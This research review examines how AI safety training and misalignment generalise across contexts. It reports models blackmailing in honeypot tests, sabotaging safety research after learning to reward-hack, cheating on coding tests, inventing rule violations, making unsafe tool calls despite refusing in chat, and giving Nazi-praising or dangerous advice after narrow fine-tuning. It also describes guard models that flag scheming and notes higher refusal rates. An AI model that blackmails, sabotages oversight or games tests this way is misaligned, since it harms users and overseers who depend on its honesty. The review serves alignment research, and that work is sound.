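The name could be a surface cue, like the capital letters in the paired test, because changing it does not make sabotage more acceptable. But the researchers have not shown that safety training created the link. The model could have learned it in pretraining, from descriptions of Claude as a well-behaved assistant. Running the same pairs on the model before its safety training would help distinguish the two explanations.

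The name might also affect which character the model plays. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that a different name detaches it from the character that safety training shaped. This fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that training teaches a model what sort of person it is. On this reading, the model is a little like a novelist, who can write a blackmailer's part without being a blackmailer. But an agent with a real email account would send the threat in either case, so the distinction hardly matters there.

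An experimenter could give the AI a different name and tell it that this is a product name for Claude. If misconduct fell to the level found with the name Claude alone, the model would be responding to its identity as Claude. If misconduct didn't fall, the name itself would matter more. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still didn't consistently identify with the Claude character. It gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

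### Good behaviour that stays in chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers gave models information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train them on tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. The models learned to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research.

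The researchers then gave the models safety training with chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misconduct to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained in some agent tests. The 70% is a share of the original rate, so a model that misbehaved in 40% of runs before the safety training, for example, could still misbehave in up to 28% of runs afterwards.

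Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to wider misconduct in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which made cheating the easiest way to pass. In one of their agent tests, adapted from the earlier research, the model acts as a trading assistant. It has information that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation.

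MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more diverse safety training was an effective remedy. This supports the variety hypothesis, but the support is weaker if the added prompts resembled the agent tests. Their main comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of context, because an agent with tools may have more opportunities to misbehave than a chatbot answering questions.

Dubiński and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the requested answer format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of code with hidden security flaws and ordinary helpful chats. The chats taught the model to behave well in chats. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%, even with only 20% flawed code in the mixture.

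The order of training also seems to matter. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on the flawed code and then on 10,000 helpful chats, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when given the coding prompt. So later chat training can sometimes remove most of a bad habit learned in another context.

### Refusals with and without tools

Models that researchers have not trained to misbehave also behave differently in chats than with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests, each as a plain chat and in versions with tools that could, for instance, transfer money or change a student's grade. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden features, such as a missing authorisation.

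Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered this share in every model, for example from 37% to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. But the versions with tools also specified which tools to use, so the wording changed along with the context.

Refusal training in chat can also affect tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven small open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. They tested the models on 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page.

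In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a fetch fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. These models still fetched pages for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four runs were inconclusive because two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one used it less often for them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and fetching a page does less damage than sending money. But their results suggest that part of the lesson can carry over from a single training context, so an experiment on variety has to measure what additional contexts add.

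### A fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to teach a model not to deceive people to reach its goal. They write 8,000 dilemmas and stage each one in four contexts: a chat, a customer's email, a code review and a shared document. They train four copies of the model on all 8,000 dilemmas, each copy in a different context. A fifth copy gets the same dilemmas, with 2,000 in each context. The researchers then test all five copies as agents managing a warehouse, a context none of them saw in training.

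If $m_i$ is the rate of misconduct after training in context $i$ alone, and $m_{\text{mix}}$ the rate after mixed training, the average benefit of mixing is

$$V=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}m_i-m_{\text{mix}}.$$

Suppose the four single-context copies misbehave in 30%, 28%, 8% and 26% of runs, in the order listed above, and the mixed copy in 12%. Then $V$ is 11 percentage points, but the copy trained only on code reviews did better than the mixed one, so the benefit may have come from the code reviews rather than from variety. If the mixed copy had misbehaved in only 4% of runs, less than any of the others, that would be better evidence that the combination taught something that no single context did. Either way, a developer who doesn't know in advance which context works best may have good reason to mix them.

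The total number of examples has to stay the same, because more data can help even without new contexts. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented honeypots in which the AI behaved well. When they enlarged the best version of this dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens, misconduct fell from about 3% to about 1%. If a study added 2,000 examples with every new context, any improvement could come from the extra data rather than the variety.

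The training answers also have to be equally good in every context. For one dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer as a last step to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Leaving out this step raised misconduct after training from about 1% to 19%. If the model that writes the training answers produces more thoughtful ones for emails than for code reviews, the mixed copy's answers will differ in quality as well as covering more contexts. Graders can check for this by comparing the answers without knowing which copy each was for.

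Finally, the test contexts must not resemble the training contexts. Training on invented honeypots lowered misconduct on the real ones but not on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way.

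Pretraining can spoil a test too, if the model has read about the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pretraining came before Anthropic published its honeypots. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a more recent rerun of two published scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage. None of the 48 responses used the harmful tool. The models may have become safer or recognised the scenarios, but either way, a test that finds no misconduct can't show whether one kind of training works better than another.

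The test also needs harmless tasks, because a model that rarely acts can look safe. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe tool calls in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. It used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

### Adding tools that the model did not need

Kutasov and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 by reinforcement learning on several mixtures of safety tasks. The basic tasks covered many topics, but most were harmful requests or jailbreak attempts with a short system prompt or none.

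For some of the mixtures, Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's request in each task but added descriptions of tools and replaced the system prompts with more varied and complex ones. These were still not agent tasks, because the tools were never useful for the request and a human user was always present. The model improved faster on the honeypot evaluations when the mixture included some of these altered tasks, though the researchers call the effect small but significant.

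Because the requests stayed the same, the model can't have improved just by learning to refuse a wider range of them. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement. Some of the new prompts also described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable, so the model had to learn the harder task of rejecting a bad argument as well as refusing in a new context. A further experiment could add only tools to one set of tasks, only varied but neutral system prompts to another, and both to a third.

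If the tools did make the difference, the model may have learned only that tools don't change whether to refuse, and nothing about context in general. Claude 4's safety tasks had almost never included tools, so a list of tools would usually have meant that the task was about something else, such as coding. Adding useless tools to harmful requests weakens that association. Similarly, varied layouts alone did not teach the network in CoinRun to seek the coin.

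The result is also about how fast the model improved, so a model with simpler training might catch up later. Anthropic has used the methods from this research in its models since Claude Opus 4.5, which did not misbehave in any of the honeypot evaluations. But Anthropic changed many parts of the training at once, so the evaluations can't show how much the varied contexts contributed.

### Variety does not always help

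Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested the effect of varied training data on guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones. They used about 85,000 labelled conversations as training data and collected seven kinds of failure that this set was meant to exclude. To check for overlap, they had a language model search samples of the training data for the feature that defined each failure. It usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

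A guard model trained on one kind of failure may get better at detecting another just because the two look alike. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues trained narrow guard models, each on the original data plus one extra kind of failure. For each failure under test, they counted the conversations caught by at least one of the six narrow models not trained on it. They compared this count with the number caught by a single broad model trained on all six other failures. If the broad model caught more, training on the failures together had probably helped.

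The table gives the results for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

| Failure absent from training | Caught by at least one narrow model (%) | Caught by the broad model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming, with a hidden harmful plan | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Secret tool calls | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| False claims about tools | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Extreme flattery | 58.8 | 58.2 |
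| Advice meant to control the user | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 68.6 | 61.2 |

Variety helped a great deal with scheming for guard models of all six sizes and types tested. It helped with secret tool calls for only some of them. For jailbreaks, the broad model did worse than the narrow ones in five of the six cases.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. The researchers set each guard model to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so six narrow models together could flag up to 6%. This advantage makes the broad model's small deficits weak evidence that variety does harm. But the broad model trained on more unsafe conversations than any narrow one, so its success with scheming may partly reflect the amount of data.

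Results from a guard model are also only indirect evidence about what an agent will do. A guard model judges conversations written by others, and it has no task of its own that misconduct could advance. An agent might recognise blackmail and still commit it, just as some models recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Feng and colleagues also varied the kind of misconduct, whereas the variety hypothesis is about teaching the same lesson in different settings. Their results still count against the claim that any added variety in safety data will improve behaviour everywhere.

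### Kinds of variety still to test

Topic is the easiest thing to vary, and Claude's safety tasks already covered many topics when the gap appeared. The tool experiment varied the available tools and the system prompt, but only together. None of these experiments changed the AI's name or the language during training while keeping the lesson fixed. They also didn't vary the length of the task or whether a human was watching, although both may matter for an agent that works alone for hours.

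The effect of the number of contexts is also largely unexplored. Comparing training on one, two, four and eight contexts, with the same total number of examples, would show whether the benefit of adding contexts levels off. With many contexts, each would have few examples, so the model might learn the lesson less well in all of them.

An especially useful experiment would test whether training a model on one kind of variety helps it handle other kinds of change. Researchers could train one copy of a model with many different sets of tools and another with a single set, call the AI Claude in every example, and then test both copies under new names. If the copy trained with many sets of tools also behaved better under new names, variety would be making the model's behavior less dependent on its surroundings in general. If it behaved better only with new tools, developers would have to anticipate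 each kind of change that a model might meet. The argument for variety from human drives depends only on this narrower effect, because the marks of status already differed between groups of foragers, and a job title or an online reputation is one more mark.

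## Training in one domain and measuring how far the value spreads

A disposition trained in a single context sometimes spreads to very different ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that spreading requires varied training contexts. In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that all contained insecure code. No user had asked for insecure code, and no answer warned about it. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

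Their test used eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. They also trained models on two control sets, one with secure code and one in which users asked for the flawed code, for instance to teach a class on security. Neither set caused broad misalignment, but the second control is weaker than it first seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 trained on that set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

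Training on harmful advice has the same effect as training on flawed code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 prompts from outside the training domain. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested eight domains, including law, mathematics and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on wrong answers in any of them made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank.

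Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding inaccurate answers. A score gives a model much less information than thousands of written examples do, so the researchers suspect that broad misconduct is easy to teach because the model already represents it.

### Comparing like with like

To measure how far a disposition spreads, an experimenter trains a model in one domain, tests it in other domains, and compares the results with those of a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Without that comparison, any change might come from the extra training alone. The experimenter should also record how well the model learned the behaviour in the training domain, and how much each test differs from the training data.

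How well the model learned matters more than one might expect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on flattery, with many different training settings. For each pair of domains, the rate of the behaviour inside the training domain largely predicted the rate outside it, whichever model or settings they used:

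$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. If $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will give them to about 31% of questions about home repairs, and a model at 90% on medicine will reach about 61% on repairs. Both models generalise in the same way, but the second has a higher rate on repairs because it has learned the unsafe behaviour more thoroughly.

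Gentler training settings therefore reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well. Changing which layers could learn worked better. The slope $\beta$ from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37 when only the last three layers could learn and 0.63 when only the first three could. The choice of layers made almost no difference for flattery, which appeared about as often outside the training domain as inside it. The relationship is also looser for some behaviours. When Mukherjee and colleagues used four models to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

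Tests can also be closer to the training data than they look. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the topic of a prompt from its task by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on harmful answers from each of the twelve combinations and tested every model on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. So moving from medical advice to financial advice is a fairly small change, and a study that changes only the topic may overstate how far a disposition can spread.

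The choice of combination mattered less for good answers. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on good answers from a single combination, nearly any combination removed most of the misalignment. But this restored behaviour the model had shown before, which may be easier than teaching something new.

### Distance inside the model

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, replaced labels such as "medicine" with a distance that they could calculate before any harmful training. They gave the original model each training prompt and recorded its internal activity at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The result is a long list of numbers. Averaging these lists over all the training prompts gives a centre, $\mu$. They then recorded the activity $h(x)$ for each test prompt $x$ and calculated

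$$d(x)=1-\frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

An invented example with only two numbers per prompt shows how this works. Two medical training prompts have the activity $(5,2)$ and $(3,4)$, so $\mu=(4,3)$. A test question about diet has $(12,5)$, and a request to repair a spreadsheet has $(0,5)$. Then

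$$d_{\text{diet}}=1-\frac{12\cdot4+5\cdot3}{13\cdot5}=1-\frac{63}{65}\approx0.03,\qquad d_{\text{spreadsheet}}=1-\frac{0\cdot4+5\cdot3}{5\cdot5}=0.40.$$

Bad medical training should affect the diet question more. Straight-line distance would give the opposite ranking, about 8.2 for diet and 4.5 for the spreadsheet, because it also counts the length of each list. In a real model, Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, straight-line distance reversed the sign of the result because the lengths varied widely while the directions were nearly the same.

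Li and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harmful dataset on 822 prompts from real users, all of which could be answered harmfully. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of at most 20, and compared the groups' average distances with their average scores. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across the twelve combinations, so answers were generally less evil the further a prompt was from the training data. In the original models, the same calculation gave −0.07.

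That is strong evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't spread evenly, but −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, and the figure comes from the layer that worked best in each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the medical, financial and sports data, and they leave more room for bad advice, so the effects of distance and open-endedness are hard to separate. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no such link between distance and open-endedness, and distance still predicted the scores.

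The measure fails for small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to the end or rewording the question could change the evil score a lot, but the correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 by fitting a direction to the scores of the misaligned models. That method requires training and testing the misaligned model first, so a developer can't use it as an advance warning.

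### The same content in a different format

One way to test the effect of distance is to move the training data further from the test questions without changing the content. Li and colleagues rewrote a set of bad medical advice as programming tasks. In one conversation, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the model wrongly says that it bars the user from donating for six months. In the new version, the model writes a program that applies the same false rule. They also rewrote a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and insecure code as conversational advice.

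Presenting the same harmful content as code instead of conversation reduced misalignment on Betley's eight questions in every model and dataset tested, by an average of 52.5%. Those questions are ordinary conversation, so the conversational versions were closer to them.

Part of the drop may come from weaker learning rather than distance. A model might learn a false medical rule less well from a program than from a sentence, and Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that this alone would reduce the spread. Testing each model on new prompts in its own training format would show how much of the drop comes from weaker learning.

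### Good behaviour from one domain

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way as the harmful behaviour discussed so far. They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and attention to risks, and twelve domains, from medicine and law to games. A language model wrote each training conversation by combining a trait with a domain, and also wrote criteria for judging the answer.

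Jagadeesh and colleagues print one conversation in which a warehouse director wants brighter lights on the robots before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. That would require a software update while most of the 620 robots are working. A good answer avoids the update if possible. Otherwise, it limits the update to a few robots that are charging, specifies when to abandon it, and states the remaining risk. Neither refusing nor simply complying would score well.

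These conversations replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data. The model beat a comparison model given equal compute on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built from the training conversations, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model also held up better under hostile prompts and later harmful fine-tuning.

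This result could still depend on the variety of the training data, which covered twelve domains. The earlier experiment, which used health conversations alone, is the better test. Scores improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of those improvements were significant. The model trained on health conversations scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible programming tasks, while the comparison model scored 0.136. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried the reverse, leaving all health and science conversations out of the twelve-domain data, and found similar gains on health evaluations.

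In another control, the researchers kept the twelve-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This brought no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven of them. The gains therefore depended on rewarding the model for behaving well in these situations, not just on giving it practice in answering questions about them.

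The model trained on all twelve domains refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

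However, seven of those 20 evaluations measured traits that the training rewarded. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and about 0.06 on the other thirteen. On a test of scheming, the two models' scores were almost identical (0.551 and 0.549), so more frequent refusal may account for most of the improvement there. The results on impossible programming tasks are much stronger evidence of real transfer, because the trained model refused those tasks less often than the comparison model and still cheated less when both attempted them.

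Jagadeesh and colleagues did not measure how far their evaluations were from the training conversations. They acknowledge that a medical question and a programming test can look very different while both depend on honesty. They see this as part of what they set out to show, since a common tendency would explain why training in one domain helps in another. The distance measure could make that idea easier to test by showing whether the health-trained model improved most on the prompts closest to health conversations.

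### Good behaviour in the wrong place

A behaviour that is right in the setting where a model learns it can spread to settings where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on answers that were all appropriate in context. In one dataset, the model advised researchers to keep their data and share it so that others could check their results. The test questions were about data that needs protection, such as the personal data of mobile app users.

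Two other datasets followed the same plan. One concerned selection by sex, which is normal when breeding animals but is discrimination when choosing employees. The other concerned animals leaping from cliffs, which a documentary can describe, though a model shouldn't recommend anything similar to a person. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of misaligned answers among the four models.

| Setting of the test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
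|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8 | 17.0–31.4 |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. Unlike emergent misalignment, it mostly stayed within the matching setting. The models gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions at most 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on those questions would miss the problem. Checking the training data would not reveal it either, because each answer is good advice to the person who asked.

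The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions in structure, so the high rates show that the effect can occur, not how common it is. They found a weaker form of the effect using a public dataset not designed for this purpose. From it they selected 391 questions that ask for a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one fears a flat tyre. Models trained on these questions were more willing to choose between groups of people, for example by avoiding older job applicants, than models trained on 391 random questions from the same dataset.

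Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions to the 1,000 examples about research data brought the privacy rate back to its original level. General safety data did not reliably help, even when it outnumbered the research examples four to one. As with refusals, disambiguating examples helped more than a large amount of unrelated good behaviour. But a developer needs to know which setting is at risk before writing them.

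Similar activity inside the model seems to be part of why misalignment spreads. In the original models, the test questions produced activity very similar to that of the training questions. When Bakman and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning while pushing the training questions' activity away from that of the test questions, misalignment fell in most cases. Some of that drop may have come from weaker learning, because the models' average error on the training answers fell from 3.99 to only 1.32, instead of 0.94.

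### A shared character or similarity to the training data

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Marks and colleagues proposed that training shifts a character that the model plays everywhere. The other account is that training changes how the model responds to certain inputs, and its responses to other inputs change to the extent that it represents them similarly to the trained ones.

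The best evidence for a shared character comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after training on bad advice. One of them, which they named the toxic persona, controlled misalignment especially well. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

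But a single evil character doesn't seem to explain all the cases. Earlier work, summarised in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), found that models trained on different narrow datasets changed in almost the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised them to 15.28%. Bakman and colleagues likewise found that their three kinds of context confusion had nearly unrelated directions.

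Li and colleagues also compared misaligned models with original models that they had told to be evil. Distance predicted the scores well after training, with an average correlation of −0.75 across four models, but hardly at all after the instruction, with an average of −0.08. They conclude that training does more than activate an evil character. The −0.08 average is misleading, though, because the correlation after the instruction was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. In the first model, the instruction produced almost the same pattern as training, which gave −0.65.

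Evidence from other traits also suggests that character can't be the whole explanation. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time and measured how the others changed. On average, the others moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait. If each trait belonged to a character, strengthening it should change the same other traits however the model learned it. But the changes after fine-tuning on examples correlated only 0.42 with the changes after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.71 between different models after fine-tuning. Some of the changes were also odd, such as models becoming more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests after fine-tuning for cooperation.

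Jagadeesh and colleagues also found only modest evidence for a common tendency. Across 13 OpenAI models, the average correlation between 33 alignment evaluations was 0.107. That is higher than chance would produce, but much lower than we would expect if each model had a single good or bad character.

The two accounts are compatible, since training could shift a character a little everywhere and more strongly near the training data. Let $m_0$ be the rate of a behaviour before training and $m(d)$ the rate afterwards on prompts at distance $d$. Then

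$$m(d)=m_0+c+s(d),$$

where $c$ is the same for every prompt and $s(d)$ shrinks to zero as prompts get further away. If only character mattered, $s(d)$ would be zero, and if only similarity mattered, $c$ would be zero. Li and colleagues' correlation shows that $s(d)$ matters but can't reveal $c$, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Average evil scores of 70, 60 and 50 at increasing distances give the same correlation as scores of 20, 10 and 0. An experimenter should therefore look at the most distant prompts that still leave room for the behaviour. If the rate there returns to its level before training, the character has not shifted in general.

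Context confusion suggests a second test, in which character and similarity predict different actions. Suppose training rewards a model for telling researchers to share their data and explaining that openness keeps science honest. One set of test prompts would resemble the training conversations but call for keeping data private, for example when the model is asked what an app should do with its users' locations. A second set would differ more from the training conversations but call for the same honesty, for example in reporting a mistake in a program.

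| Test prompt | If training shifted a conscientious character | If the behaviour spread by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Users' locations (close, but sharing is wrong) | Advises protecting the data | Advises sharing the data |
| Mistake in a program (distant, but honesty is right) | Reports mistakes more often than before | Reports mistakes as often as before |

A model that shared the locations and also became more honest about its mistakes would show both effects. Bakman and colleagues' results resemble the upper right cell, but their training answers gave little evidence of a conscientious character rather than a general preference for keeping and sharing data. The health-only model resembles the lower left cell, if programming tests are distant from health conversations.

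Whether training needs varied contexts also depends on which account is right. If behaviour spreads by similarity, more contexts help because a new situation is more likely to be close to one of them. An experimenter should therefore measure the distance from the new situation to the nearest training examples. Measuring the distance to the average of all the examples would hide the benefit, since the average of medical and programming prompts may be far from both. If training instead shifts the model's character, one domain may be enough, provided its examples leave little doubt about what kind of character would give those answers.

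## Teaching the principle as well as the examples

Examples show a model what to do but often don't show why. Developers can supply the reason, either in the training answers or in documents the model reads before fine-tuning. If Tyre is right that the wish for status works in new surroundings because it is attached to a concept, describing a concept to a model might also help its dispositions carry over to new contexts, even if all the training examples come from one context.

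### Changing only the reasons

To test this separately from variety, developers have to keep the contexts and the demonstrated actions fixed and change only the explanation. For example, they could train four copies of a model on the same medical chats, in which the honest answer is always cautious, adding a different kind of sentence for each copy. They could then ask each copy about the programmer's broken code.

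| Added to every cautious answer | Prediction for the broken code |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Hedges, if the copy learned the cue |
| A remark about the clinic's opening hours | Hedges, if the copy learned the cue |
| The state of the evidence, such as "only one small trial has tested this" | Says the code will fail |
| A taste for caution, such as "an adviser should never commit" | Hedges |

The remark about opening hours controls for length, since a longer answer gives the model more text to learn from. The remarks about small trials and about never committing both fit the training answers, but they imply different answers when the evidence is clear. If both remarks made the model speak plainly about the code, the content of the reason would not explain the improvement.

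Including the reason for an action can make a training set less ambiguous without adding any new actions. For example, the answer "It is not certain that this works" fits honesty and habitual hedging equally well. If the answer also mentions that there has been only one small trial, honesty fits better.

Research outside alignment gives some grounds for expecting this to work. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents that had to pick the odd one out among several objects generalised significantly better when their training included explanations. They also did better on the training tasks, so part of the gain came from learning those tasks properly. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), training on written rationales as well as correct labels improved results on unfamiliar language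 tasks, especially in smaller models, even when the models answered without writing a rationale.

### Reasons inside the answers

Kutasov and colleagues used a design close to this one to try to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in the honeypot evaluations. They had Claude respond to thousands of invented scenarios similar to the tests, and kept only the responses in which it declined to misbehave. Training on about 10,000 of these lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%, a small improvement for training so close to the test.

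The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction added to the system prompt, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people. Claude again declined to misbehave in every response they kept, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations, whereas before it had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave. Training on these responses lowered misconduct to about 3%. Some datasets differed in size, but the results were similar when the researchers cut each one to 8,000 responses.

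These reasons appeared in the answer a user would see, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning for this training data.

The comparison is good evidence that demonstrating the right choice is not enough, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. The plainer responses contained some reasons too. In one published example, a model that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. The extra instruction may also have changed what the model did after declining. A model that has just read about transparency may report a problem to its managers instead of continuing its work without mentioning it. A cleaner test would compare the better responses with copies that omit only the sentences giving reasons, so that every action stayed the same.

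### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In another dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. Usually the user had a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a security engineer at a power grid is losing ground to automated attacks. Human staff have to approve any defence that affects more than 10% of the network, and the engineer asks how far to raise that limit. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what caused an earlier accident that cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the defences that are easy to reverse.

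Training on three million tokens of such conversations reduced misconduct in the honeypots to about 1%, while training on invented honeypots took about 85 million tokens to do the same. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audits, where training on invented honeypots brought no improvement. A developer who tested the two models only on the honeypots would have rated them equally safe.

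Principles may not explain all of this, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. In one the AI acts, while in the other it talks, and Claude revised the advice more thoroughly. It improved the user's question, drafted an answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving the questions unimproved made almost no difference, with misconduct at 2%. Without the final rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no training.

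The unrevised answers came from a model that had instructions to follow the constitution, so they probably contained plenty of ethical reasoning. Giving reasons therefore seems to help only if the reasons are good. Kutasov and colleagues don't report what the rewriting changed. Graders could find out by comparing the two versions of each answer to see whether the advice changed or only the argument for it.

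### Identical examples, different documents

Developers can also describe the principle in documents that contain no conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model spec, a developer's written account of how a model should behave. They generated many documents discussing the spec, trained a base model on them, and then fine-tuned it on example conversations.

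Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. In the example conversations, the model preferred certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because the cheeses are cheap, because they are American, or for no further reason. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

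The copies learned different values. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The demonstrated actions were identical, so the difference must come from the documents. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

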